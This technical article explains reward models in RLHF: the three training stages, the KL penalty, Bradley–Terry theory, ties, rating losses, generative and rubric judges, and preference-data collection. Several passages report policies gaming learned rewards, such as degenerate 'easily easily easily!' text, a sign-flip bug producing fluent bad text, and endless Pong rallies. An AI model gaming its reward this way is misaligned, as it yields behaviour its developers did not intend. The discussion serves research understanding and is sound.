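# Reward Models in RLHF for Mid-Sized Open Language Models: Training, Validation and Adaptation to Tasks

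## What a reward model does in the training pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will pick. Training then pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model stands in for people because they are far too slow and expensive to judge every answer produced during training.

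The method suits tasks that are hard to specify but easy to judge. For example, no one has a formula for a tactful email, but most readers can say which of two drafts is better.

### Origins

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used a learned reward model for Atari games and simulated robots before the method was applied to chatbots. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A network trained on those choices then supplied the reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 such comparisons, collected in under an hour, without a hand-written reward function.

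*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. With 5,000 human comparisons, the model learned to continue stories in a cheerful tone, and labelers preferred its continuations to the untuned model's 88% of the time. In summarization, after 60,000 labels, the model mostly copied sentences from the article. Labelers preferred this to summaries written by people, perhaps because copying is quick to check when the instructions stress accuracy. The reward model had learned the labelers' preference for copying, which was not quite what the researchers wanted.

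A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained their labelers more closely and collected comparisons in batches for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the recipe to general requests from users. Labelers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Although these models are long out of date, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) still describes the same three stages as the standard pipeline.

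### One prompt through three stages

Zeng and colleagues use the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment.

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in internet text. A person writes a good answer to the student, suggesting an apology, a reason and a new date, and training raises the probability of that answer token by token. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. Lambert says in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF that 1,000 to 10,000 good examples can be enough within one domain, and that about a million prompts are enough for an excellent general model.

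One reason to go beyond imitation, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, is that it doesn't distinguish between errors that matter and errors that don't. An invented fact and a harmless synonym both count as departures from the example.

In the second stage, reward modeling, the SFT model writes two answers to the student. In this example, one is the polite template and the other advises saying you were busy, since professors have to deal with it. A labeler picks the polite one. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer form a preference pair. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer that returns a single number, and training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. If, for illustration, the scores were 1.2 and −0.8, the gap would be 2. The Bradley–Terry model, which turns a gap between scores into a probability, would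 then predict that labelers prefer the polite answer in 88% of such comparisons. After training on many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because it saved compute and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

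The third stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no new human labels. The policy, the copy of the SFT model being trained, receives prompts without answers and writes its own. Suppose it writes four replies to the student and the reward model scores them 1.2, 0.4, −0.2 and −0.8. The best reply scores 1.4 above the average of the other three, so the update makes its tokens more probable. The update also makes the worst reply's tokens less probable, because that reply scores about 1.3 below the average of the others. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts in this stage.

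Lambert describes the reward model as playing the role of the environment. An Atari game provides its own score, but in RLHF the team has to build a model to produce the score, and then trains the policy against that model, mistakes included. Teams can repeat the second stage with new answers from the improved policy, though most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from the SFT models.

### What the policy maximizes

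The third stage does not maximize the reward alone. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $D$, $y$ is an answer from the policy $\pi$, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second compares how probable an answer is under the policy with how probable it was under the SFT model. Averaged over the policy's own answers, that log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the second term charges the policy for moving away from its starting point. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price.

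Ziegler and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ for news summaries. With that value and rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1, if the policy has become four times as likely to write the polite answer, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, which lowers the answer's score from 1.2 to 1.06. Small shifts add up over a long answer. If the policy has made each of 100 tokens 22% more probable, the log-ratio is about 20 and the penalty is about 2, which lowers the same score of 1.2 to about −0.8.

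Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and to keep its answers close to those seen in training by the reward model, whose scores have some basis there. When Ziegler and colleagues left out the penalty and used a classifier of positive reviews as the reward, the policy produced strings like "easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive.

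The KL penalty can keep text readable, but only the reward determines which readable text the policy learns to write. A bug in the same project showed this. A code change flipped the sign of the reward but left the pull toward natural language in place, and the model learned to write fluent text of exactly the kind that labelers had instructions to rate lowest.

There is also a formula for the policy that would maximize the objective exactly:

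$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy reweights each of the SFT model's answers by the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$, so errors in the score are exponentiated too. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that the reward model overrates by 0.3 gets about 20 times the weight it should. Real runs stop short of this optimum (Ziegler and colleagues measured a considerable gap after two million sampled answers), but training moves toward it, so a modest flaw in a reward model can matter a good deal.

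Three algorithms for raising the objective come up again and again:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), adjusts each token's probability according to how much better or worse things went than a second learned network, the critic, had estimated, and clips the update so that a large jump gains nothing.
- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied to RLHF, samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others, as in the example of the student.
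- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), measures each answer against the mean and standard deviation of its group and keeps PPO's clipping, but has no critic.

GRPO removes the critic but still needs a source of reward. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a reward model scoring the group of sampled responses.

The choice of algorithm has a large effect on memory use. PPO can require four models in memory: the policy, a frozen copy of the SFT model, the critic and the reward model. At 70 billion parameters and two bytes per parameter, each full-sized model takes 140 gigabytes, before the extra memory that training needs. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that most of PPO's machinery is unnecessary because a fine-tuned language model starts close to the desired policy. In their tests, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss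 on average, and RLOO did better than PPO on every dataset and model they tried. All three methods still maximize the reward model's score, though, and none can correct errors in it.

### Other uses and substitutes

A team can use a reward model without doing reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged and moves the extra computation from training to inference. Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answers, and Lambert presents it as a natural step before full RLHF. Reward models also help with smaller decisions. For example, Ouyang and colleagues picked their final SFT model by its reward model score.

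Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the same objective and rearranges the formula for the ideal policy, so that an answer's reward becomes $\beta$ times the log-ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the SFT model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The policy's own probabilities can therefore serve as the score, and the team trains directly on the preference pairs, much as in supervised learning. However, standard DPO learns from a fixed set of answers and gets no feedback on new answers its policy would write. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO outperformed DPO throughout their experiments, which used models such as Llama-7B.

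When a program can check the answer, a team can train without learned preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verifiable reward, a function that gives a fixed score for a correct answer and zero otherwise. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes the usual sources of verification as known solutions in mathematics and test suites in programming. Some of these runs also drop the KL penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does for mathematical reasoning with a rule-based checker. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that many reasoning projects now turn the penalty off. A likely reason is that a rule checking for the right final number gives gibberish no reward, so the penalty is less necessary.

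Learned rewards are still in use in 2026 because the student's email, like a story, a summary or a piece of advice, has no correct final number to check. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted the requests in their reward model data, open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%, and classification and question answering only about 18%. Those figures describe one company's users in 2022, and the share of requests with checkable answers has probably grown as more people use models for programming. Responses to the other requests still need a judge. Some teams now use a generative reward model, a language model that writes out an assessment before giving its verdict, but it is also a learned judge and can be wrong.

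### Mid-sized models and borrowed rewards

"Mid-sized" here means roughly 7 to 100 billion parameters, which is large enough to be useful and small enough for a team outside the largest laboratories to fine-tune. Such a team often uses a reward model that someone else has released instead of training its own, mainly to avoid the expense of collecting labels. InstructGPT's labels came from about 40 contractors, who had to pass a screening test and learn detailed instructions, and who needed someone available to answer their questions. They ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs, for a total of roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

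A borrowed reward model was trained on other people's preferences about other models' answers, so it may misjudge the answers of the model being trained. Christiano and colleagues ran into a similar problem in 2017. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies.

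Training a new reward model does not guarantee a good one either. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a reliable reward model is hard to train and that a poor one can greatly affect the resulting policy. It is also not obvious in advance what a reliable one looks like. In a side experiment, Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labelers whose data was not used in training, and the models picked the preferred answer 69.6% of the time. This is close to the 72.6% rate at which the labelers who supplied the training data agreed with one another. The same recipe produced a policy that people preferred to a model more than 100 times its size, which nobody could have predicted from the 69.6%. A team with a candidate reward model, whether homemade or downloaded, can run tests like this one that take little compute before starting reinforcement learning. It needs to know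 which of these tests, if any, can show that the reward model is good enough to justify the compute for reinforcement learning.

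## Theory: turning preferences into a score

Preference labels compare two answers, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each individual answer, including answers that nobody has compared. Most reward models turn these labels into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a method for ranking items from paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From choices to a loss

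The model gives each answer a positive strength $p$ and assumes that people choose answer $i$ over answer $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. An answer with twice its rival's strength wins two times out of three. A network's output can be negative, so the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* writes each strength as $p=e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

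$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The gap between two scores is therefore the log odds that people prefer one answer to the other. A gap of 0 means 50%, and a gap of 1 means 73%.

Maximum likelihood then picks the network parameters $\theta$ that make the collected labels as probable as possible. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns it into a loss to minimize:

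$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{c,i})-r_\theta(x_i,y_{r,i})\big)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer to prompt $x$ and $y_r$ is the rejected one. A statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that with fixed features this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

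### One training step

The team starts from an SFT or instruction-tuned checkpoint. This model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B), and its output layer turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The team replaces the output layer with a scalar head, which is a linear layer with a single output. It runs the prompt and the chosen answer through the network and applies the head to the hidden state of the last non-padding token, because in a model that processes text left to right, only that hidden state can depend on the whole answer. It scores the rejected answer the same way, using the same network.

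Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one scores 0.4. The first row below shows the result for these scores, and the other rows show it with the scores swapped or both raised by 5.

| Chosen score | Rejected score | Gap | Probability of the label | Loss | Gradient weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
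| 6.2 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

The gradient weight is the size of the push that the pair gives to the network. Differentiating the loss for one pair gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\big(1-\sigma(r_c-r_r)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta r_c-\nabla_\theta r_r\big)$$

so the weight is the probability that the model gave to the wrong answer. Pairs that it already gets right with confidence hardly change it, and confident mistakes change it most. This is sensible if the labels are correct, but a mislabeled pair also looks like a confident mistake.

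A small example shows how one training step changes the weights. Suppose the hidden state holds only two numbers, one for politeness and one for length. The chosen answer has (1, 3), the rejected answer has (0, 2), and the head's weights are 0.6 and 0.2. The scores are then 1.2 and 0.4, and the predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred is 0.69. The two answers differ by 1 on both features, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the step adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.69) × 1, or 0.031, to both weights. The scores become 1.32 and 0.46, and the predicted probability rises to 0.70.

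The rejected answer's score went up too, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. The length weight rose as much as the politeness weight, although the labeler may have cared only about politeness. Separating the two requires other pairs in which the polite answer is the shorter one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) similarly notes that if most of the preferred answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, a real reward model may favor detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant.

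In practice, the step also updates the rest of the network, so both the features and their weights change. According to the textbook, teams usually train on the data only once to avoid overfitting.

### Scores without a zero

The last row of the table implies that a score of 3 for an answer to one prompt and 1 for an answer to another is no evidence that the first answer is better. Adding the same constant to both scores for a prompt doesn't change the preference probability, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write this as $r_1(x,y)=r_2(x,y)+c(x)$ and note that the two reward functions have the same likelihood on any preference dataset.

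More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) explains that in the classical setting, fixing one constant determines every score, provided that chains of comparisons connect all the items. Chess players are connected this way through their games, but answers to different prompts aren't, because nobody compares a reply about a late assignment with a recipe. In a reward model, only the shared neural network connects them, and *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that comparisons are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons link.

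The term $c(x)$ cancels in best-of-N, RLOO and GRPO because they all compare answers to the same prompt. It also drops out of the formula for the ideal policy, where it multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor. But it matters when scores are compared across prompts. A team that keeps every answer scoring above 2 may be selecting for prompts with a high $c(x)$ more than for good answers. Subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt removes $c(x)$. Chen and colleagues use the average score of a fixed policy's answers as the reference. Ouyang and colleagues made a simpler correction, shifting all scores by one constant so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero, but this doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

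Liu, Shi and Sun describe models in which each annotator has a reliability $a$, and the probability of a choice is $\sigma\big(a(r_c-r_r)\big)$. If the dataset doesn't record who labeled what, training recovers only the product of reliability and gap, so more consistent labelers produce larger score gaps for the same answers. The scale of the scores matters in reinforcement learning because doubling every score has the same effect on the objective's ideal policy as halving the KL coefficient $\beta$. A $\beta$ that worked with one reward model may therefore be far too weak or too strong with another.

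### When people disagree

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single score per answer determines them, only the difference between scores matters, and the pairs are independent, with no effect from who labeled them. Real data violate all of these assumptions to some extent, which raises the question of what the fitted scores mean.

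*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when people disagree and every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average probability of beating the others. The rule counts how many people prefer an answer but ignores how much it matters to them.

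Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are high-income and value an answer that omits the grant at 1.0 and one that mentions it at 0.9, while the other 20% value them at 0 and 1. The answer that mentions the grant is worth more on average, 0.92 against 0.80. But 80% of users prefer the other answer, so the reward model scores the one with the grant 1.39 lower (the natural logarithm of 80/20), and reinforcement learning teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out.

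The same thing happens when one dataset mixes criteria. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, people labeled some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the reward model's input doesn't include which criterion they used. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the network to output a distribution of scores for each answer. A wide distribution flags an answer on which the criteria conflict. Penalizing the width made their model much less likely to prefer jailbroken responses, in which a chatbot complies with a harmful request because the user tricked it.

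Anonymous pairwise labels can't fully reveal the disagreement, however. If half of the annotators strongly prefer answer A and half strongly prefer answer B, the votes split evenly, just as they would if everyone were indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three answers. Tracking which annotator gave each label is another way to detect the disagreement, and probably the cheaper one if the labeling platform already stores annotator identities.

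A third explanation for an even split is that one answer is much better but annotators can't see why. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calls such comparisons "hard because hidden", as opposed to "hard because close". For example, annotators who have two minutes per pair may split over a fluent answer with a subtle factual error. Bradley–Terry training then treats the two answers as almost equally good, and more votes from equally hurried annotators would only reinforce this mistake.

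Even without hidden flaws, close pairs need many labels. Xing derives a lower bound on the number of labels needed to tell which of two answers people favor. With a 10% chance of error, a gap of 0.8 needs at least 4 labels and a gap of 0.1 needs at least 256. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so a reward model depends on similar pairs to average out the noise.

### When preferences don't add up

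Transitivity in this model constrains the strength of preferences as well as their order. If people prefer A to B 69% of the time and B to C 69% of the time, both score gaps are 0.8, so the gap between A and C must be 1.6 and people must prefer A to C 83% of the time. Xing shows that scores can reproduce all the probabilities only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons.

When they don't, the fitted ranking can be wrong even though the majority prefers the better answer in every pair. In Xing's example, A is the best of three answers and C the worst. C's flaw is easy to spot next to B but hard to spot next to A. At one setting, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first because B has the higher Borda count, winning 64% of its comparisons on average to A's 60%.

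Xing looked for cycles in 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, after removing ties and rarely compared pairs. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in log odds, against 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone. The excess is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small, and the best single score per chatbot lost only about 0.003 bits of information per vote. The analysis pools votes over all prompts and voters, which can create cycles or hide larger ones in particular kinds of prompt. On this evidence, cycles seem less worrying than disagreement and hidden flaws.

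*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general account of the fit, in which training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real preferences in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The scores therefore depend on which pairs are labeled as well as on the labels themselves.

They also give a condition under which the model holds exactly: given the prompt, the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two separate distributions. The score is then

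$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

the log of how much more common the answer is among chosen answers than among rejected ones. One implication is that if a strong model wrote all the chosen answers and a weak one all the rejected ones, the score measures resemblance to the strong model, including its habits of style. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the condition fails badly when someone makes the chosen answer by editing the rejected one, since the two are then far from independent.

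### Coverage of the answer space

A reward model also has to have seen comparisons relevant to the answers it will score. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity that they call connectivity:

$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test answers}}\,[f-g]}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two scoring functions the network could represent, and $\Delta f$ is the difference between the scores $f$ gives the two answers in a pair. If $\lambda$ is near zero, two functions can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree about the answers that matter, and we can't determine from the labels which function is right.

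To test the idea on real data, they trained four linear heads on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. They then tested all four heads on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
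| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The margin is the typical size of the learned gaps. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasize safety, did worst despite large margins. SHP had the best coverage but small margins, and came second. This evidence is limited because there were only four datasets, connectivity ranked the two safety datasets in the wrong order, and the test labels came from another reward model. In experiments with synthetic data, low connectivity reliably meant poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. For a team using a borrowed reward model, the test answers in this formula are the ones the team's own policy generates.

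### Equally good answers

The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie, but voters declared ties in 31% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons that Xing started from. If a labeler has to choose between "red" and "green" as a color of the rainbow, the choice is random, but the loss still pushes the two scores apart. Over many such pairs, these effects should cancel. With few pairs, they can leave an arbitrary preference for red, which reinforcement learning then amplifies until the policy rarely writes anything else. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) includes questions like this one to test whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

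The simplest repair is to count a tie as half a win and half a loss, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes in earlier work on chatbot rankings. The loss for the pair becomes

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(r_2-r_1)$$

which is lowest when the scores are equal.

A more complete fix is to give ties their own probability. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, in which a win requires the gap in scores to clear a threshold $\alpha$. This gives $P(\text{win})=\sigma(r_1-r_2-\alpha)$ and $P(\text{loss})=\sigma(r_2-r_1-\alpha)$, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With $\alpha=0.69$, two answers with equal scores win, lose and tie about a third of the time each. At a gap of 0.8, the better answer wins 53% of the time, ties 29% and loses 18%. *Reward Learning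 From Preference With Ties* (2024) applied this kind of model to reward learning and reported benefits, but had no human-labeled dataset with ties to test it on. Many labeling projects discard ties or never offer the option, so they lose the most direct evidence that two answers are equally good.

### Other losses

Some labelers also say how strongly they prefer an answer. A margin loss uses this by requiring a wider gap for stronger preferences:

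$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r_c-r_r-m\big)$$

Suppose the chosen answer is rated 5 out of 5 and the rejected answer 2, and the scores are 1.2 and 0.4 as before. Using the rating difference as the margin, $m=3$, raises the gradient weight from 0.31 to 0.90. Dividing the difference by its maximum of 4 gives $m=0.75$ and a weight of 0.49. *UltraFeedback* (2023) normalized its margins to between 0 and 1 because mismatched rating scales could make training unstable. With a margin, the score gap is also no longer the log odds of a choice. According to the textbook, Meta used a margin for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale.

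If people rate each answer on several attributes, such as helpfulness and honesty, the network can predict the ratings directly. It then has one output $r_k$ per attribute and minimizes the squared distance to the ratings $a_k$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-a_k\big)^2$$

These scores take their zero and unit from the rating scale, so comparing them across prompts makes some sense. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that least-squares regression recovers the average of people's valuations. In the chatbot example, regression would favor the answer that mentions the Pell Grant. But people find it harder to give consistent ratings than to pick a winner, and one rater's 4 may be another's 3.

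Reinforcement learning requires a single reward, so the team has to combine the attribute scores, usually as a weighted sum $R=\sum_k w_k r_k$. Suppose one answer scores 4 for helpfulness and 2 for honesty, and another scores 3 and 4. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 favor the first answer, 3.4 to 3.3, while equal weights favor the second, 3.5 to 3.0. Bradley–Terry training sets this trade-off implicitly, but with a weighted sum the team has to choose the weights and can change them without retraining the reward model. If the scores come from separate Bradley–Terry models, the team should first put them on a common scale, or the scores with the widest spread will dominate the sum. A team with both preference and rating labels can also train on a weighted sum of the two losses, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{rating}}$.

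With several ranked answers to one prompt, the simplest approach is to split the ranking into pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling those pairs into the dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, because each answer turned up in many separate updates. They put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(c,r)}\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)$$

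This also saves compute, because the network has to process each answer only once, however many pairs it belongs to.

The Plackett–Luce model treats the ranking as a whole. It assumes that people pick the best answer from the full set, then the best of the rest, and so on:

$$P(\text{ranking})=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_{k}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_{j}}}$$

where $r_1$ is the score of the top-ranked answer. For scores of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.2, the probability of that order is 0.59 × 0.65, or 0.38. With two answers the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) analyzed this approach, and the early open models Starling 7B and 34B used it.

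When answers can be marked right or wrong, a reward model can be trained without comparisons. An outcome reward model learns to predict, at every token, whether the solution will end in a correct answer, and a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Both train on labels for single answers, so their outputs are probabilities that mean the same thing on every prompt. For open-ended requests, according to the textbook, none of the changes to the Bradley–Terry loss has become standard, and experiments comparing them are needed to determine which are worth using.

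### Reward models that write out a judgment

A scalar reward model must compute its score in a single pass through the network. A generative reward model keeps the language model's output layer and produces text, so it can, for example, write out a calculation before marking an answer right or wrong.

Any capable chat model can do this with a suitable prompt. The textbook reprints a widely used one from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. It contains the user's question, both answers, and instructions to ignore the answers' order and length and to write a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. The verdict has a fixed format, so a few lines of code can extract it. For the student who needs to email a professor, the judge might write that answer A apologizes and proposes a date, while answer B is likely to annoy the professor, and then give the verdict A.

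Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, describe how to train such a judge by reinforcement learning, starting from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The judge is now the policy:

1. The judge receives a prompt and two answers from a preference dataset and samples a written judgment.
2. A parser extracts the verdict.
3. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise.
4. An algorithm such as PPO makes the tokens of successful judgments more probable.

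This is a verifiable reward, with the preference label serving as the correct final answer. Suppose the judge samples four judgments of one pair and three match the label. Under RLOO, each of the three gets an advantage of 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, and the fourth gets −1. If all four match, all four advantages are 0 and the pair provides no training signal. The reward checks only the verdict, so a judgment that picks the right answer for a bad reason also earns 1. Lai and colleagues add a second model to check the reasoning.

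The training inherits everything that is wrong with the labels. If most annotators missed a factual error, a judge that catches it earns 0.

To train a chatbot with the finished judge, the team has to turn its verdicts into rewards. There are several ways to do this:

- The judge compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer, and the reward is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Judging both orders and averaging cancels a preference for whichever answer comes first.
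- The judge compares every pair of answers in a group, and each answer's reward is its share of wins. This is Borda count again, now within the group.
- The judge rates each answer separately, say from 1 to 10. Malik and colleagues tested generative judges both by having them pick the best of four answers and by having them rate each one, and reported whichever worked better for each model. Coarse ratings often tie, and a group in which every answer gets a 7 gives GRPO nothing to learn from.
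- The team samples several judgments and uses the fraction that favor an answer, which gives a finer score at a higher price.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric replaces the general question of which answer is better with a list of specific ones. For the student's email, a person or a language model might write four criteria: it apologizes (weight 2), it proposes a new date (3), it invents no excuse (3), and it stays under 120 words (1). The judge marks each criterion $c_k$ as met (1) or not (0), and the reward is the weighted share:

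$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A reply that meets everything except the third criterion scores 6/9, or 0.67. A program can check the word count, so only the other three criteria need a judge. A rubric can apply to a category of prompts or to a single prompt. Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether answers rightly complied or refused, using rubrics for different categories of request.

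Rubrics may help with Xing's hidden flaws, because a criterion like "invents no excuse" gives the judge something specific to check. They also make a low score easy to explain. But the reward doesn't measure anything the rubric leaves out. A reply could meet all four criteria and still be cold or confusing, and the reward would not train the policy to avoid that. The weights are also a matter of judgment, like the weights on rated attributes.

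### What the judgments cost

A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, so for models of the same size, compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. For example, a group of eight answers to one prompt might have 200 tokens in the prompt, 500 in each answer and 200 in the judge's instructions or rubric. A written comparison might take 600 tokens and a rubric assessment 300.

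| Method | Assessments | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total relative to scalar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar reward model | 8 | 5,600 | 0 | 1 |
| Rubric, one answer at a time | 8 | 7,200 | 2,400 | 1.7 |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 8 | 11,200 | 4,800 | 2.9 |
| Comparison of every pair | 28 | 39,200 | 16,800 | 10 |

Judging each comparison in both orders doubles its cost, and a separate call for each rubric criterion multiplies the cost of the rubric.

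These ratios understate the difference in running time. A network can read an answer's 500 tokens in parallel but has to write a judgment one token at a time, so a 600-token judgment takes 600 sequential passes through the network, while a scalar model needs one. Batching judgments uses the hardware more fully but doesn't make any single judgment finish sooner. In this example the policy writes 4,000 tokens for its eight answers, and a judge that compares every pair writes four times as much.

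## Annotation studies: how preference data is collected and cleaned

Scalar and generative reward models both learn from preference labels, so flaws in the labels affect both. Annotation studies examine where the prompts and answers came from, how often annotators agree, and how much a reward model improves when a team corrects or removes doubtful pairs.

### Prompts and answers

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took most prompts from people trying out earlier versions of the model. They removed prompts that shared a long opening, accepted at most 200 per user, and put each user's prompts in only one of the training, validation and test sets. Near-identical prompts from one user in both the training and test sets would have inflated the reward model's test accuracy.

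A team without its own users can draw on public chat logs. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 human-labeled comparisons. They took coding and multilingual prompts from ShareGPT and general and science prompts from WildChat-1M, two collections of people's conversations with chatbots. They sampled the WildChat prompts by topic and complexity so that the set would cover hard requests as well as common ones.

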